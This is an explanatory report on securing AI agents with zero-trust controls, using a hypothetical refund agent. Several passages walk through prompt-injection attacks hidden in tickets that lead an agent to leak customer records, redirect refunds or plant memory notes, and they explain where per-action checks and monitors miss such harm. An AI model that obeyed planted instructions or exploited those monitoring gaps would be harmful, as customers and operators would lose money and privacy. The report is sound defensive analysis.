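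The Key Practices call for operators to define each agent's intended security boundaries and scope of action, according to The Vanguard USA. A threat model also needs to include the actions that the agent's access makes possible, intended or not. In the table, a reversible action is one the retailer can erase, a compensable action is one it can offset with a new action, and an irreversible action is one it can neither erase nor offset. The retailer's own services enforce the hourly maximums.

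| Action | Intended use | What the access permits | Class | Maximum per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The current ticket and its sender's record | Any ticket and all 40,000 customer records | Reversible: the harness discards the text after each ticket | 6,000 records |
| Change a record | Correct a detail at the customer's request | Any field of any record, including the email address and payout account | Reversible: the database keeps the old values | 1,200 changes |
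| Issue a refund | One payment for a valid return | Up to $200 to the payout account on any record, any number of times | Compensable: the retailer can charge the customer's stored card | 120 refunds |
| Send email | Tell the customer the result | Any text to any address | Irreversible | 600 emails |
| Write to memory | Note a recurring problem | Any text, which the agent rereads with every later ticket | Reversible: staff can delete the note | No limit |

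Only email is irreversible by itself, which makes the agent look fairly safe. But the picture changes when the retailer considers the actions in pairs. Five actions make ten pairs, and four of them are particularly harmful:

- **Change a record and issue a refund.** The agent replaces a customer's payout account with a stranger's and pays $200 into it. The retailer can restore the record, but it has no card on which to charge the stranger. In the opposite order, the agent could pay a refund and then alter the record so that the order appears never to have had one.
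- **Read records and send email.** The agent sends customers' data to an outsider, and the retailer cannot get it back.
- **Change a record and send email.** Suppose the retailer allows email only to addresses in its customer records. The agent can get around this by changing an address first.
- **Read a ticket and write to memory.** A planted instruction becomes a note that affects thousands of later tickets. Deleting the note does not recover the refunds that the agent issued because of it.

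The first pair combines a reversible action with a compensable one, but the retailer may never recover the money. An operator who classified each action separately would miss this risk.

Real sequences are longer than two steps. According to Lebanon24's summary of BeyondTrust's research, coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten commands per request. Even the refund agent's five actions allow 3,125 (5⁵) possible five-step sequences, too many for anyone to review. Reviewing pairs of actions is a workable compromise because a harmful sequence will often contain a harmful pair.

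### The worst loss per hour

The harness works on many tickets at once, so the agent could reach all the hourly limits together. The retailer estimates that it would spend $5 on notifying and helping each customer whose data got out. It also estimates that a clerk who costs $30 an hour needs three minutes to check and restore a changed record. The worst hour then costs:

- **Refunds:** 120 × $200 = $24,000, if the retailer recovers none of it.
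- **Disclosed data:** 6,000 records × $5 = $30,000. The limit of 600 emails hardly helps, because ten records fit easily into one email.
- **Changed records:** 1,200 × 3 minutes = 60 hours of work, or $1,800.

The total for one hour is $55,800, and the refunds are 20 times those of a normal hour. If the problem starts when the staff go home and they find it eight hours later, the refunds come to $192,000 and the repairs to $14,400. The cost of the disclosed data reaches $200,000 after 6 hours and 40 minutes and then stops growing, because the agent has sent out all 40,000 records. The total for the night is $406,400.

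This figure is an upper limit on the losses the retailer chose to count, and it does not measure how likely they are. It leaves out harm to customers and to anyone who receives a fraudulent email from the retailer's address. Its advantage is that, as long as the limits hold, it is the same whether the cause is a thief with stolen credentials, a hidden instruction or a misread policy. Saul wants operators to know, before an incident begins, the cost of doing nothing, which for this agent is up to $55,800 an hour.

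The calculation also shows which limits are too high. The payment service allows 120 refunds an hour, although the agent normally issues 30. A limit of 40 would cut the worst hourly loss from refunds to $8,000 and leave some room for a busy hour. The retailer should repeat the exercise whenever the agent's access changes, since a sixth action would add five new pairs to check.

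## Which zero-trust assumptions hold for agents and which fail

The hourly limits in the threat model cap the retailer's losses, but within those limits a wrong refund goes through as easily as a correct one. The policy decision point has to judge each request, and Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets for how it and the rest of a zero trust architecture should work. Each tenet assumes something about the requester, and some of those assumptions are false for an agent.

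### The seven tenets

In the table, "holds" means a tenet works about as well for agents as for people and ordinary software. "Holds if applied per action" means the operator has to check every tool call, not only every login. "Does not reach the problem" means the measure is worth taking, but an agent can satisfy it completely and still do serious harm.

| Tenet | What it presupposes about the requester | Is this true of an agent? | Verdict |
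|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Treat all data sources and computing services as resources | The requester is separate from the resources it uses | Partly: what the agent reads also steers it | Holds |
| 2. Secure all communication, wherever it comes from | The main dangers are impostors, eavesdroppers and altered messages | Partly: a genuine message can carry a harmful instruction | Holds |
| 3. Grant access per session, with the least privilege the task needs | The requester's aim stays the same during a session | No | Holds if applied per action |
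| 4. Decide by dynamic policy, based on identity, the state of the device and possibly behaviour | Identity and past behaviour indicate what the requester is trying to do | Often not | Does not reach the problem |
| 5. Monitor the integrity and security of all assets | Sound equipment and software do what their owner intends | No | Does not reach the problem |
| 6. Authenticate and authorise dynamically and strictly before allowing access | A repeated check can expose a requester that has changed | Only if the check covers the action itself | Holds if applied per action |
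| 7. Collect as much information as possible and use it to improve security | Requests and network traffic show what happened | Partly: they don't show why the agent acted | Holds |

An inventory of resources is as useful for agents as for other systems. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a zero trust approach in which agents, datasets, tools and execution pipelines each need their own verification and access controls. The retailer would therefore list the refund agent's memory separately from the agent, with its own access rules. It should also record who can write to each resource, since any text the agent reads is an entry point for an attack.

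Secure communication means encrypting messages and verifying who sent them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that both sides prove their identity whenever an agent calls a service or another agent. This keeps out impostors, but a ticket with a hidden instruction can still reach the agent over an encrypted connection. Encryption also hides the agent's traffic from network monitors. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attestation is All You Need* that this includes the connection between an agent and its LLM, which operators have to allow. A retailer that wants to inspect what its agent sends should do so in the harness, before encryption.

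### Sessions are too long

Rose and colleagues call for access to be granted per session and accept that the requester may have been checked "sometime recently". This assumes that the requester's aim stays the same during the session. A person who logs in at nine to pay invoices probably still wants to pay invoices at ten, but an agent's aim can change as soon as it reads new text. If the refund agent logs in once for an eight-hour shift, a single check covers about 240 refunds, and a hidden instruction in the first ticket could influence all of them.

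Starting a new session for each ticket would help, because an instruction in one ticket could then reach later tickets only through the agent's memory. It would not protect the current ticket, because the agent reads the ticket and acts on it in the same session, and a check at the start of the session happens before the agent reads the text that might mislead it. The retailer needs a check after the agent reads the ticket and before it issues the refund.

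The wording of the NIST document allows this. Its definition of zero trust refers to "per-request access decisions", while its tenet refers to sessions. The difference rarely matters for an employee whose purpose stays the same, but an operator of an agent should follow the definition and decide access for each request.

### Identity does not show purpose

Suppose the refund agent asks to send an email. The policy decision point can verify that the request came from the refund agent, that the agent is allowed to send email, and that it is running on an approved server. These checks don't show whether the agent is answering a customer or following an instruction that a thief hid in a ticket.

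Li and colleagues call this kind of confused deputy a hijacked authorised agent. They study research computing clusters, where an agent typically works with all the permissions of the scientist who started it. A hijacked agent's credentials and file access are genuine, so stricter identity checks would not help.

Ordinary permissions also contain too little detail to settle the matter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that a typical permission to send email does not record the task, the recipient or what the message may contain. A user who tells an agent to "summarize and send the report" has stated a goal, and the model works out the steps. Nobody has recorded, in a form a server could check, which report or recipients the user meant.

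In an example from *ToolFence* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay a stated amount to the recipient named in a bill. The agent has to read the bill and call the payment tool, so a policy that only lists permitted tools has to allow both. But text in the bill could mislead the agent into making a different payment with the same tool. To catch this, the policy has to compare the payment's amount and recipient with the user's request.

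Delegation makes the purpose even harder to establish. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) considers a user who gives a task to agent A. A passes part of it to agent B, which passes a smaller part to agent C. If an attacker gains control of A after it has handed out the work, B and C still have valid credentials and may be carrying out the attacker's plan. Checking only C will not reveal this. Khan and Syed distinguish the authority an agent received from the part of it the agent may use at a given moment. The usable part can shrink when another agent in the chain is compromised, without anyone revoking a credential.

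This is partly an old problem. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious employee, can still reach whatever the account permits. They also warned in 2020 that an attacker might turn a software agent into what amounts to a confused deputy. They were discussing agents that help to administer security, but the warning applies equally to the refund agent. The main difference is that an agent's purpose is easier to change. Someone who wants an honest clerk to steal has to bribe, threaten or deceive them, but a stranger may be able to redirect an agent with one paragraph in a ticket.

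### Past behaviour is a weak guide when tasks vary

Zero trust already partly addresses misused accounts. Rose and colleagues describe two ways a policy engine can evaluate requests. A singular trust algorithm treats each request by itself, while a contextual one also considers the requester's recent history. In their example, an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, and a contextual algorithm raises an alert when the number suddenly exceeds 100. They prefer contextual algorithms but accept that an organisation's equipment may not support them.

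Comparing an agent's activity with a baseline works fairly well for a refund agent, which does the same job all day. A jump from 30 refunds an hour to 120 is easy to detect. The method works poorly for a general office agent that summarises one contract on Monday and compares 2,000 invoices on Tuesday. A threshold low enough to catch a data theft on Monday would stop the legitimate work on Tuesday. A change of model can also alter how an agent does a familiar task, so the operator may have to rebuild the baseline.

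Even when an agent's job is steady, counting its requests won't detect harm done at its usual pace. Li and colleagues argue that behaviour analytics would report nothing about a hijacked agent, because its activity still looks consistent with its role. That is too strong for an agent that suddenly copies an entire database, but it is right about a single email containing someone else's record, because the refund agent sends emails all day and one more will not stand out.

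### A sound device does not mean a sound context

Security software checks a laptop against a known good state, with approved programs, current patches and no malware. An operator can check an agent's server and harness in the same way, and can confirm that nobody has replaced the model. But the agent's next action also depends on its context, the text that the harness assembles for the model at each step. This text has no known good version, because every new ticket changes it. So the refund agent can run on a fully patched server with the correct model and still follow a stranger's instruction.

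In some systems even the standing instructions can change. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on autonomous AI in healthcare, describes the agent framework OpenClaw, which keeps an agent's persona and operating instructions in text files, all of which the agent can rewrite, and adds them to the context on every turn. An integrity check will show that a file has changed, but not whether the change was a useful update or the result of an injection. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by making the instruction files read-only for the agent. This doesn't work for tickets, because they have to come from outsiders.

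### Repeated checks and better records

Rose and colleagues want the system to keep re-evaluating trust, for instance after a certain time, when the requester asks for a new resource or when its activity looks unusual. If the requester is a person, asking for a fresh code from their phone can expose a thief who has taken over the session. If it is an agent, the harness presents the same credentials again, and the check succeeds whatever the agent is trying to do. Repeating the identity check therefore adds little for an agent. The useful part of this tenet is authorisation, a fresh decision on whether the requested action is allowed.

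The position of the enforcement point also matters. Rose and colleagues compare the zone behind it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint counts as trusted, and they want that zone to be as small as possible. The retailer therefore needs separate checkpoints for the customer database, the payment service and the email service, because a single checkpoint in front of the harness would leave all three in the same trusted zone.

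Good records help with agents as with any other system, but ordinary records show only which account made which request. The operator also needs the text the agent read before each request, because it may be the only evidence of why the agent acted. Rose and colleagues warn that stored monitoring data becomes a target for attackers and should have the most restrictive access rules. The warning applies especially to an agent's records, which may contain every ticket and customer detail the agent has read.

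### Permitted steps can form a forbidden sequence

The refund agent may read a customer's record and may send email, but it must not email the record to a stranger. Suppose a thief sends in a ticket with a hidden instruction to do exactly that:

1. **The agent reads the ticket.** The policy allows this.
2. **It requests another customer's record.** The policy allows this as well, because the agent's access covers all 40,000 records.
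3. **It emails the contents to the thief.** The policy allows the agent to send email, so the message goes out.

The decision point applied its rules correctly each time. But the retailer's real rule is that a message containing data from a customer's record may go only to that customer, which depends on the connection between the steps. The data's destination is not yet known when step 2 is checked, and a check on step 3 covers the recipient and the text but not where the text came from.

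A simple improvement would be to let the agent email only the person who sent the current ticket. This stops the agent from writing to an unrelated address, but it does not stop this theft, because the thief sent the ticket and is an approved recipient. The retailer could also let the agent read only that sender's record. The two rules together block the theft, but they work because someone considered reading and emailing in combination and wrote a rule for each. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined actions as one of the main unresolved gaps in the research they reviewed. They add that none of the underlying security principles is new, and that the difficulty comes from combining them in a system that chooses its own steps and reads untrusted text.

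Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a related failure, in which small permitted disclosures add up to more than the user agreed to. They gave a calendar task to an agent running on Qwen3-30B. With no guard, it exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs, although each action was permitted. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 failures, which is no measurable improvement, while one that kept a running total of the disclosures prevented all of them. An agent running on Gemma-4 never failed in 60 runs. The tasks were small and artificial, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in a business, but they do show that checking actions one at a time can miss cumulative disclosures that a running total catches.

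Even a monitor that watches an entire run cannot detect some violations. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell coworkers when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free, but the meeting is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable by itself. Only a comparison of the two runs suggests that the confidential reason influenced the offer, so someone who sees enough offers might be able to guess the reason.

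In simplified notation, the rule for any two runs *t* and *t′* is:

*if task(t) = task(t′) and allowed(t) = allowed(t′), then disclosed(t) = disclosed(t′)*

Here *allowed* means the information that the task entitles the agent to use, such as which slots are free. A monitor that checks each run in isolation cannot enforce this rule. When a run is compared with itself, so that *t′* is *t*, the disclosures are identical, so every single run complies with the rule. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run pass and will detect no violations, however intelligent it is.

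Pandey and colleagues also tested nine language models on such cases. When the models judged the steps one at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked a step in three trials. When given both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials, and the other flagged it in 17. A monitor could therefore catch these violations by comparing runs, but none of the six protection mechanisms the researchers surveyed does so.

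For the retailer, this limit matters less than the stolen record. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no leak of this kind in 80 runs, and the operator can often prevent such leaks by withholding the secret from the agent. The scheduling assistant, for example, needs to know that a slot is busy but not the title of the meeting.

### Do agents break zero trust?

Much of the criticism applies to incomplete implementations of zero trust, not to the architecture that Rose and colleagues describe. Some organisations verify a requester at login, give it a fixed set of permissions and never check it again. An agent is dangerous in such a system, as is a stolen laptop. Rose and colleagues warn against treating every later request as valid because the requester once logged in. They also call for policies that change with circumstances and may take behaviour into account.

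Many zero-trust deployments fall short for agents. NIST and 24 collaborators built the examples in its practice guide from commercially available products. An organisation that bought such products for its staff and partners may check people and laptops thoroughly but hardly check what a program does with its permissions. Rose and colleagues describe their tenets as an ideal that an organisation may not fully achieve, and they expect most organisations to combine zero trust with older defences indefinitely. The criticism of common practice is therefore important, but it does not refute the design.

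Applying the design fully limits how much data an agent can leak. Suppose the refund agent normally reads about 50 customer records an hour, and the retailer's policy engine blocks any request that would take it past 60 in an hour. A faulty or hijacked agent could then leak at most 480 records in an eight-hour night, which would cost $2,400 instead of the $200,000 in the threat model. The retailer sets this limit with a contextual trust algorithm of the kind NIST described in 2020.

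But those 480 customers would still lose their privacy, and every request would have passed every check. Even when zero trust is fully applied, the policy engine has no reliable information about the purpose of a request, the source of the text that prompted it, or where data from an earlier step is going. Khan and Syed fairly argue that an ordinary check is not inherently insecure because it lets agent C proceed after an attacker has taken over agent A, since the check never received the information about A. They concede that a sufficiently flexible policy engine could use that information if someone supplied it. Such an engine could also use a ticket number or a label that marks text as coming from a stranger. Most of the remaining problem is therefore missing information, and an operator can supply some of it without abandoning zero trust. The violations that appear only when someone compares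 runs need a different kind of monitoring.

Rose and colleagues apply the zero-trust tenets to work within an organisation or with its partners, but not to anonymous public services. The Philadelphia police could not demand credentials from everyone who might have seen a murder, so their tip form had to accept a submission from Anthropic's agent. In such cases, only the agent's operator can apply zero trust, by checking requests before they leave its own systems.

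### Extending the framework or building a new one

The six agencies (the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners) want organisations to secure agents within their existing frameworks. They regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, because these systems run on ordinary hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats. Organisations can therefore use proven methods, such as least privilege and continuous monitoring, instead of a separate set of rules for AI. The agencies recommend aligning controls for agents with NIST's zero trust guidance and call for a policy decision on each action. They also admit that governance designed for people does not always work well for agents.

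The incidents of 2025 and 2026 support this position well. Replit's most important fix was separating its development and production databases, which is standard practice. The attackers who stole the Drift tokens used them much like any other stolen credentials. An operator who treated agents as entirely new might overlook such familiar weaknesses.

Those who want a different model reply that more checks of the same kind add no information about what the agent is trying to do. Li and colleagues (three researchers at Texas Tech University and one at Nvidia, which sells AI hardware) propose that the operator declare before each task which files, tools and network destinations the agent needs and how much data it may move. A monitor outside the agent compares its behaviour with the declaration. The best argument for this approach is that the monitor does not have to recognise an attack. An agent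 that exceeds its declared limits has gone wrong, whether because of an injection, a bad tool or its own mistake. The limits also expire when the task ends, while an account's permissions may remain for years.

Two more proposals put the decisions outside the model. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) treats each agent as an independent principal and is meant for agents that work across several organisations. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) uses zero trust to establish identity and adds a layer that governs the agent throughout its work, including approvals and compliance checks. UPA describes itself as a complement to zero trust, and Li and colleagues likewise say they extend its principles from identity to behaviour. The dispute is therefore smaller than some of the titles suggest, since both sides want each action checked by a component that the agent cannot persuade.

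They differ mainly on whether a declaration of the task should be one more input to the existing policy engine or the basis of a new system. The first option seems better for most operators, because they keep protections that still work and have fewer systems to maintain. Under either option, the hardest step is writing down the purpose in a form that software can check. This is feasible for "refund the sender of this ticket, up to the price of the returned item". It is much harder for "find ways to reduce our cloud costs", where the operator uses an agent because nobody knows the necessary steps in advance. A declaration narrow enough to prevent most of the harm would also block useful work. Li and colleagues suggest that an LLM could derive the limits from a description of the task, but then the model's misunderstanding could end up in the policy. In their tests, the declared limits alone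 caught only 75% of the attacks.

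## Controlling each action: identity, permissions and approval

Before the retailer can write useful rules for its refund agent, the payment service must be able to distinguish the agent from everyone else. The retailer can give the agent its own identity, let several agents share one, or let the agent use the identity of the person it works for. The choice matters most when somebody has to revoke the agent's access or find out what it did.

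| Identity | Effect of revoking it | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| One per agent | Stops that agent only | Which agent acted |
| Shared by several agents | Stops all of them, including those that work properly | Only that one of the group acted |
| Borrowed from a user | Locks out the user too | The user's name, even when the agent acted |

Coding agents often act under a programmer's identity because they run on the programmer's own computer. Trent (2026) notes in *One Prompt, Ten Commands* that the operating system and older security tools attribute most of such an agent's actions to the user. If the agent deletes a file, the log will usually show the programmer as having deleted it.

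The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also want operators to keep a registry of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse any key that isn't in the registry. BeyondTrust (2026) reports that some organisations run well over 1,000 agents, many of them unknown to the security team, and that agents often hold long-lived keys that nobody replaces. BeyondTrust sells products that find such agents, so its figures need some caution.

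### Short-lived credentials

The agencies advise operators to replace permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job ends. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential. If the refund agent's token expires after 15 minutes, a thief could at worst use up one hour's limits, or $55,800 in the threat model. A key that works all night exposes the retailer to $406,400. A short lifetime doesn't help if the thief also steals the credential that the agent uses to get new tokens, or if the agent itself is hijacked, because a hijacked agent renews its token as usual.

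Keys issued by another company are harder to manage because only that company can revoke them, and the account's owner, who has to request this, may not know that a key has leaked. In October 2026 the coding service OpenCode told some users that keys they had stored with it had leaked, according to Lebanon24. The keys gave access to accounts with AI providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. An operator should therefore record who issued each of its agents' keys and who can have it revoked.

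### Delegation from a user to an agent

When an agent works for a particular person, a server should know about both of them. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts, can do this. Its token-exchange extension of 2020 defines a token with one field for the subject, the person whom the request serves, and another for the actor, the program that sends it. In simplified form, a token for the refund agent might contain:

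- **Subject:** customer 18204
- **Actor:** refund agent
- **Task:** ticket 5017
- **Rights:** read the customer's record
- **Expires:** 10:15

The customer database can then allow only what both parties may do:

*rights in use = rights of the subject ∩ rights of the actor*

This token opens only one record, because the customer may read only one, even though the agent by itself may read 40,000. That would prevent the theft described earlier of another customer's record. The ticket system has to fill in the token's subject from the customer's login, because an agent that took the name from the ticket's text could be fooled.

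The same formula doesn't work for refunds, because customers aren't allowed to issue them, so that right is never in both sets. The retailer has to grant it to the agent itself and restrict it with a policy.

Rights should shrink again when an agent passes work to a sub-agent. If the refund agent starts a sub-agent to check a delivery date, the sub-agent only needs to read one delivery record. Its token should cover that record, last a few minutes, and permit no refunds or emails. The service that issues tokens must enforce this by refusing any right that the parent agent lacks or the subtask does not need. The six agencies want operators to forbid agents from changing their own privileges, and to require that every delegation have an expiry time and a record of the whole chain of grants.

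A token can list the earlier agents in such a chain, but the OAuth extension specifies that servers should base their decision on the current actor and treat earlier ones as background information. The format therefore does not solve the problem Khan and Syed raised, in which an attacker takes over agent A after it has handed work to B and C. An operator who wants C to lose its rights in that case has to add a rule that revokes them.

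NIST has not settled these questions yet. Its draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. OAuth is a strong candidate because the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, already relies on it. Other candidates include SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which can create and revoke identities across many systems.

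The paper asks the public how to handle delegation on behalf of a user, and how to define least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. It also asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. The retailer would benefit from both, because staff could use a permanent identity to cut off the agent and a task number to connect each payment to a ticket.

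Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. The project aims to produce a practice guide for agents inside organisations. Its initial phase excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not help the gym or the Philadelphia police.

### One refund, step by step

Once the payment service knows which agent is asking and for which ticket, the retailer can check each refund against a policy. A short one might read:

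```
Allow a refund if:
  - the warehouse has scanned the returned item
  - the sender of the ticket bought that item
  - the amount is no more than the price paid
  - the payment service shows no earlier refund for it
  - the payout account has not changed in the past 7 days
If all of these hold but the amount is over $100, ask a clerk.
Block every other refund.
```

Suppose a customer has returned a $38 kettle and asks for the money back:

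1. **The agent makes a request.** The model asks for a tool call that refunds $38 for the kettle.
2. **The enforcement point holds it.** This component sits in front of the payment service. It checks the agent's token and forwards the request to the decision point.
3. **The decision point collects the facts.** It gets the scan from the warehouse, the buyer and price from the order system, and the history of refunds and payout accounts from the payment service.
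4. **The decision point applies the policy.** All five conditions hold and the amount is under $100, so it allows the refund.
5. **The enforcement point releases the request.** The payment service pays the customer, and the log records the request, the facts and the decision.

If a hidden instruction in the ticket had raised the amount to $200, the decision point would have blocked the refund because the kettle cost $38.

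The policy is only as reliable as the facts it uses, so those facts have to come from systems that the agent cannot write to. The payment service's own refund history is a safer source than the customer's record, which the refund agent can change. The seven-day condition deals with the most expensive pair of actions in the threat model, replacing a payout account and then paying into it.

This policy limits the agent's payouts to the value of returned goods. In a normal hour that is about $1,200, or somewhat more if the agent also pays claims it should have refused. The threat model's worst case was $24,000.

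### Policies that change with the task

The refund policy can stay the same for months because every ticket involves the same kind of work. A general office agent needs a different policy for each task, and nobody has time to write them all by hand. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to write the policy and ordinary software to enforce it. The rules allow or forbid particular tools and can restrict their inputs, such as the recipient of a message. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

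In one example, a user tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy only lets the agent search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on the messaging service Slack, so the LLM proposes adding the tools for this to the policy. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the LLM proposes allowing messages only to that name. One of the recent emails then contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

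An attacker could try to trick the LLM into permitting this, so Progent checks every proposed change with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules allows anything that another does not. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if:

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

Restricting the Slack recipient passes this test, but someone has to approve adding the Slack tools or permission to send email because those changes fail it. The agent's permissions can therefore be reduced automatically, but any expansion needs approval.

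Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. The agent and the policy writer both ran on GPT-4o. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, which has ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

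These figures are impressive partly because the researchers automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the first policy. When they kept it unchanged throughout a task, only 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. The LLM writes this policy before the agent reads any outside content, so a planted instruction cannot influence it. An operator can do the same without Progent by fixing an agent's permissions before it opens the first email or web page.

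*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simpler language in which people write the rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the agent must ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the LLM reconsider.

Researchers testing AgentSpec gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds and report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of the unsafe runs. Its rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. In a separate test with a household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task. The share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so the rules kept it from finishing about one in 13 of the safe tasks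 it would otherwise have completed.

AgentSpec's results are harder to apply to a business. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, and a real operator doesn't get such a list in advance. The dangerous instructions also came from the user, not from text planted by an outsider, so the results can't be compared directly with Progent's. Rules that an LLM wrote from a few examples caught 87.26% of the risky code in cases the LLM had not seen, which is probably the better guide to how well rules work against new risks.

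There is little evidence from 2026. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and because a planted instruction may cause an update that loosens the rules. The solver now catches such an update, but an inattentive approver can still accept it. The criticism comes from analysis rather than a new test, so it doesn't change the measured rates. Pandey and colleagues' experiment is more worrying for rules of this kind, because a guard that judged one action at a time barely reduced harmful disclosures. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better or worse. Only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 with no defence, and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

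### Tracking where data came from

Progent checks the contents of a tool call but not where they came from. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, tracks where data comes from. One LLM reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program, which fixes the order of the steps. A second LLM, which has no tools, extracts details such as names and dates from untrusted text. The software that runs the program labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, and checks the labels before every tool call.

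The refund agent's program could have five steps: read the ticket, find the order, check the return, pay or refuse, and email the customer. A hidden instruction could not add a step. If data from another customer's record got into the email, the data's label would show that only that other customer may receive it, and the software would block the message. The decision point in the earlier theft did not have this information.

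The software can't determine from labels whether a statement is true. If a ticket falsely claims that a parcel arrived empty, CaMeL can record that the claim came from the customer but can't detect that it is false. The design is also awkward for a task such as "do what Alice's email asks", because the steps are in the untrusted text. Shi and colleagues, who are promoting a competing system called Progent, write that CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete and requires changes to the agent's internal design. Progent instead fits between an existing agent and its tools, which matters for anyone who buys an agent and cannot rebuild it. Shi and colleagues also mention FIDES, a related system that labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness. Someone has to assign those labels to every source beforehand.

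### Which actions need a person

A policy can also require a person to approve a request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want human approval for actions that have a high impact or where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Deleting logs should always require human approval. The operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

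Having a person approve every action is impractical because agents take so many. BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands from 132,000 requests on its customers' computers in four weeks. Trent points out that not all of these commands necessarily ran, but the full count is still the right one for estimating the work of approval, because a person would have to review each command before knowing whether it would run. Anthropic found a similar ratio in its coding agent, Claude Code, which takes around ten actions per prompt on average and sometimes over 100.

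At ten seconds per command, the reviewers would need:

*1,280,000 × 10 seconds = 12,800,000 seconds ≈ 3,560 hours*

A person who works 40 hours a week works 160 hours in four weeks, so this would take 22 full-time reviewers. They would also do it badly. If one command in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each would check 2,880 in an eight-hour day and see a harmful one about every three and a half days. Few people would still be reading carefully by then, and ten seconds is hardly enough to understand a complicated command.

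If a policy instead settled 99% of the commands, a person could review the remaining 12,800 at one minute each in 213 hours, little more than one full-time job. Whether a policy can sort commands that well depends on the work. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. However, the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, and a busy clerk might do worse.

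The retailer could have a clerk approve refunds over $100 and any change to a payout account. Requests that come in at night can wait until morning, since a customer who gets $150 a few hours later loses little. A sent email can't be undone, but there are too many emails for the clerk to approve. A policy can let through those that go to the sender of the ticket and contain only that customer's data, and hold the rest.

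The clerk should see the facts from the order system as well as the agent's explanation. An approval should cover one exact amount and recipient, expire soon and work only once, which matters if staff later restore the agent from a checkpoint.

For actions with moderate stakes, the six agencies suggest that several agents approve a request together. This costs less than human approval, but agents that run on the same model and read the same ticket may make the same mistake. The retailer should at least give the approving agent only the facts that the policy uses, not the ticket's text.

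### Permitted actions taken for a bad reason

None of these controls can stop an agent from doing something permitted for a bad reason. Suppose a customer returns a worn pair of $60 shoes, and the ticket contains a hidden instruction to treat them as unworn. The warehouse has scanned the shoes, the customer bought them, and the amount matches the price. The decision point allows the refund, as would a clerk who saw only those facts. The retailer could add the warehouse's assessment of each item's condition to the policy, but each such addition covers only a case that someone has anticipated.

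Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not defend against attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. They removed two AgentDojo tasks of this type, in which planted text steers the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, so the 1.0% rate does not cover them. Progent also does not check what an agent writes in its answers.

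Policies also cannot make an agent act. If the refund agent misreads the returns policy and turns down customers who are owed money, it sends no request for the decision point to examine. To catch the error, the retailer would have to notice the unusual number of refusals or read a sample of closed tickets.

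## Detecting an incident, keeping the evidence and stopping the agent

If the refund agent refunds worn shoes or turns away a customer with a valid claim, none of its controls will catch it, and ordinary security alarms probably won't go off either. Many companies collect their logs in a SIEM (security information and event management system), which searches them for signs of attack. Standard SIEM rules react to volume, speed and known attack patterns, according to a response programme for agent incidents in SC Media, a security news outlet. An agent that makes permitted calls with valid credentials at its usual pace won't trigger these rules.

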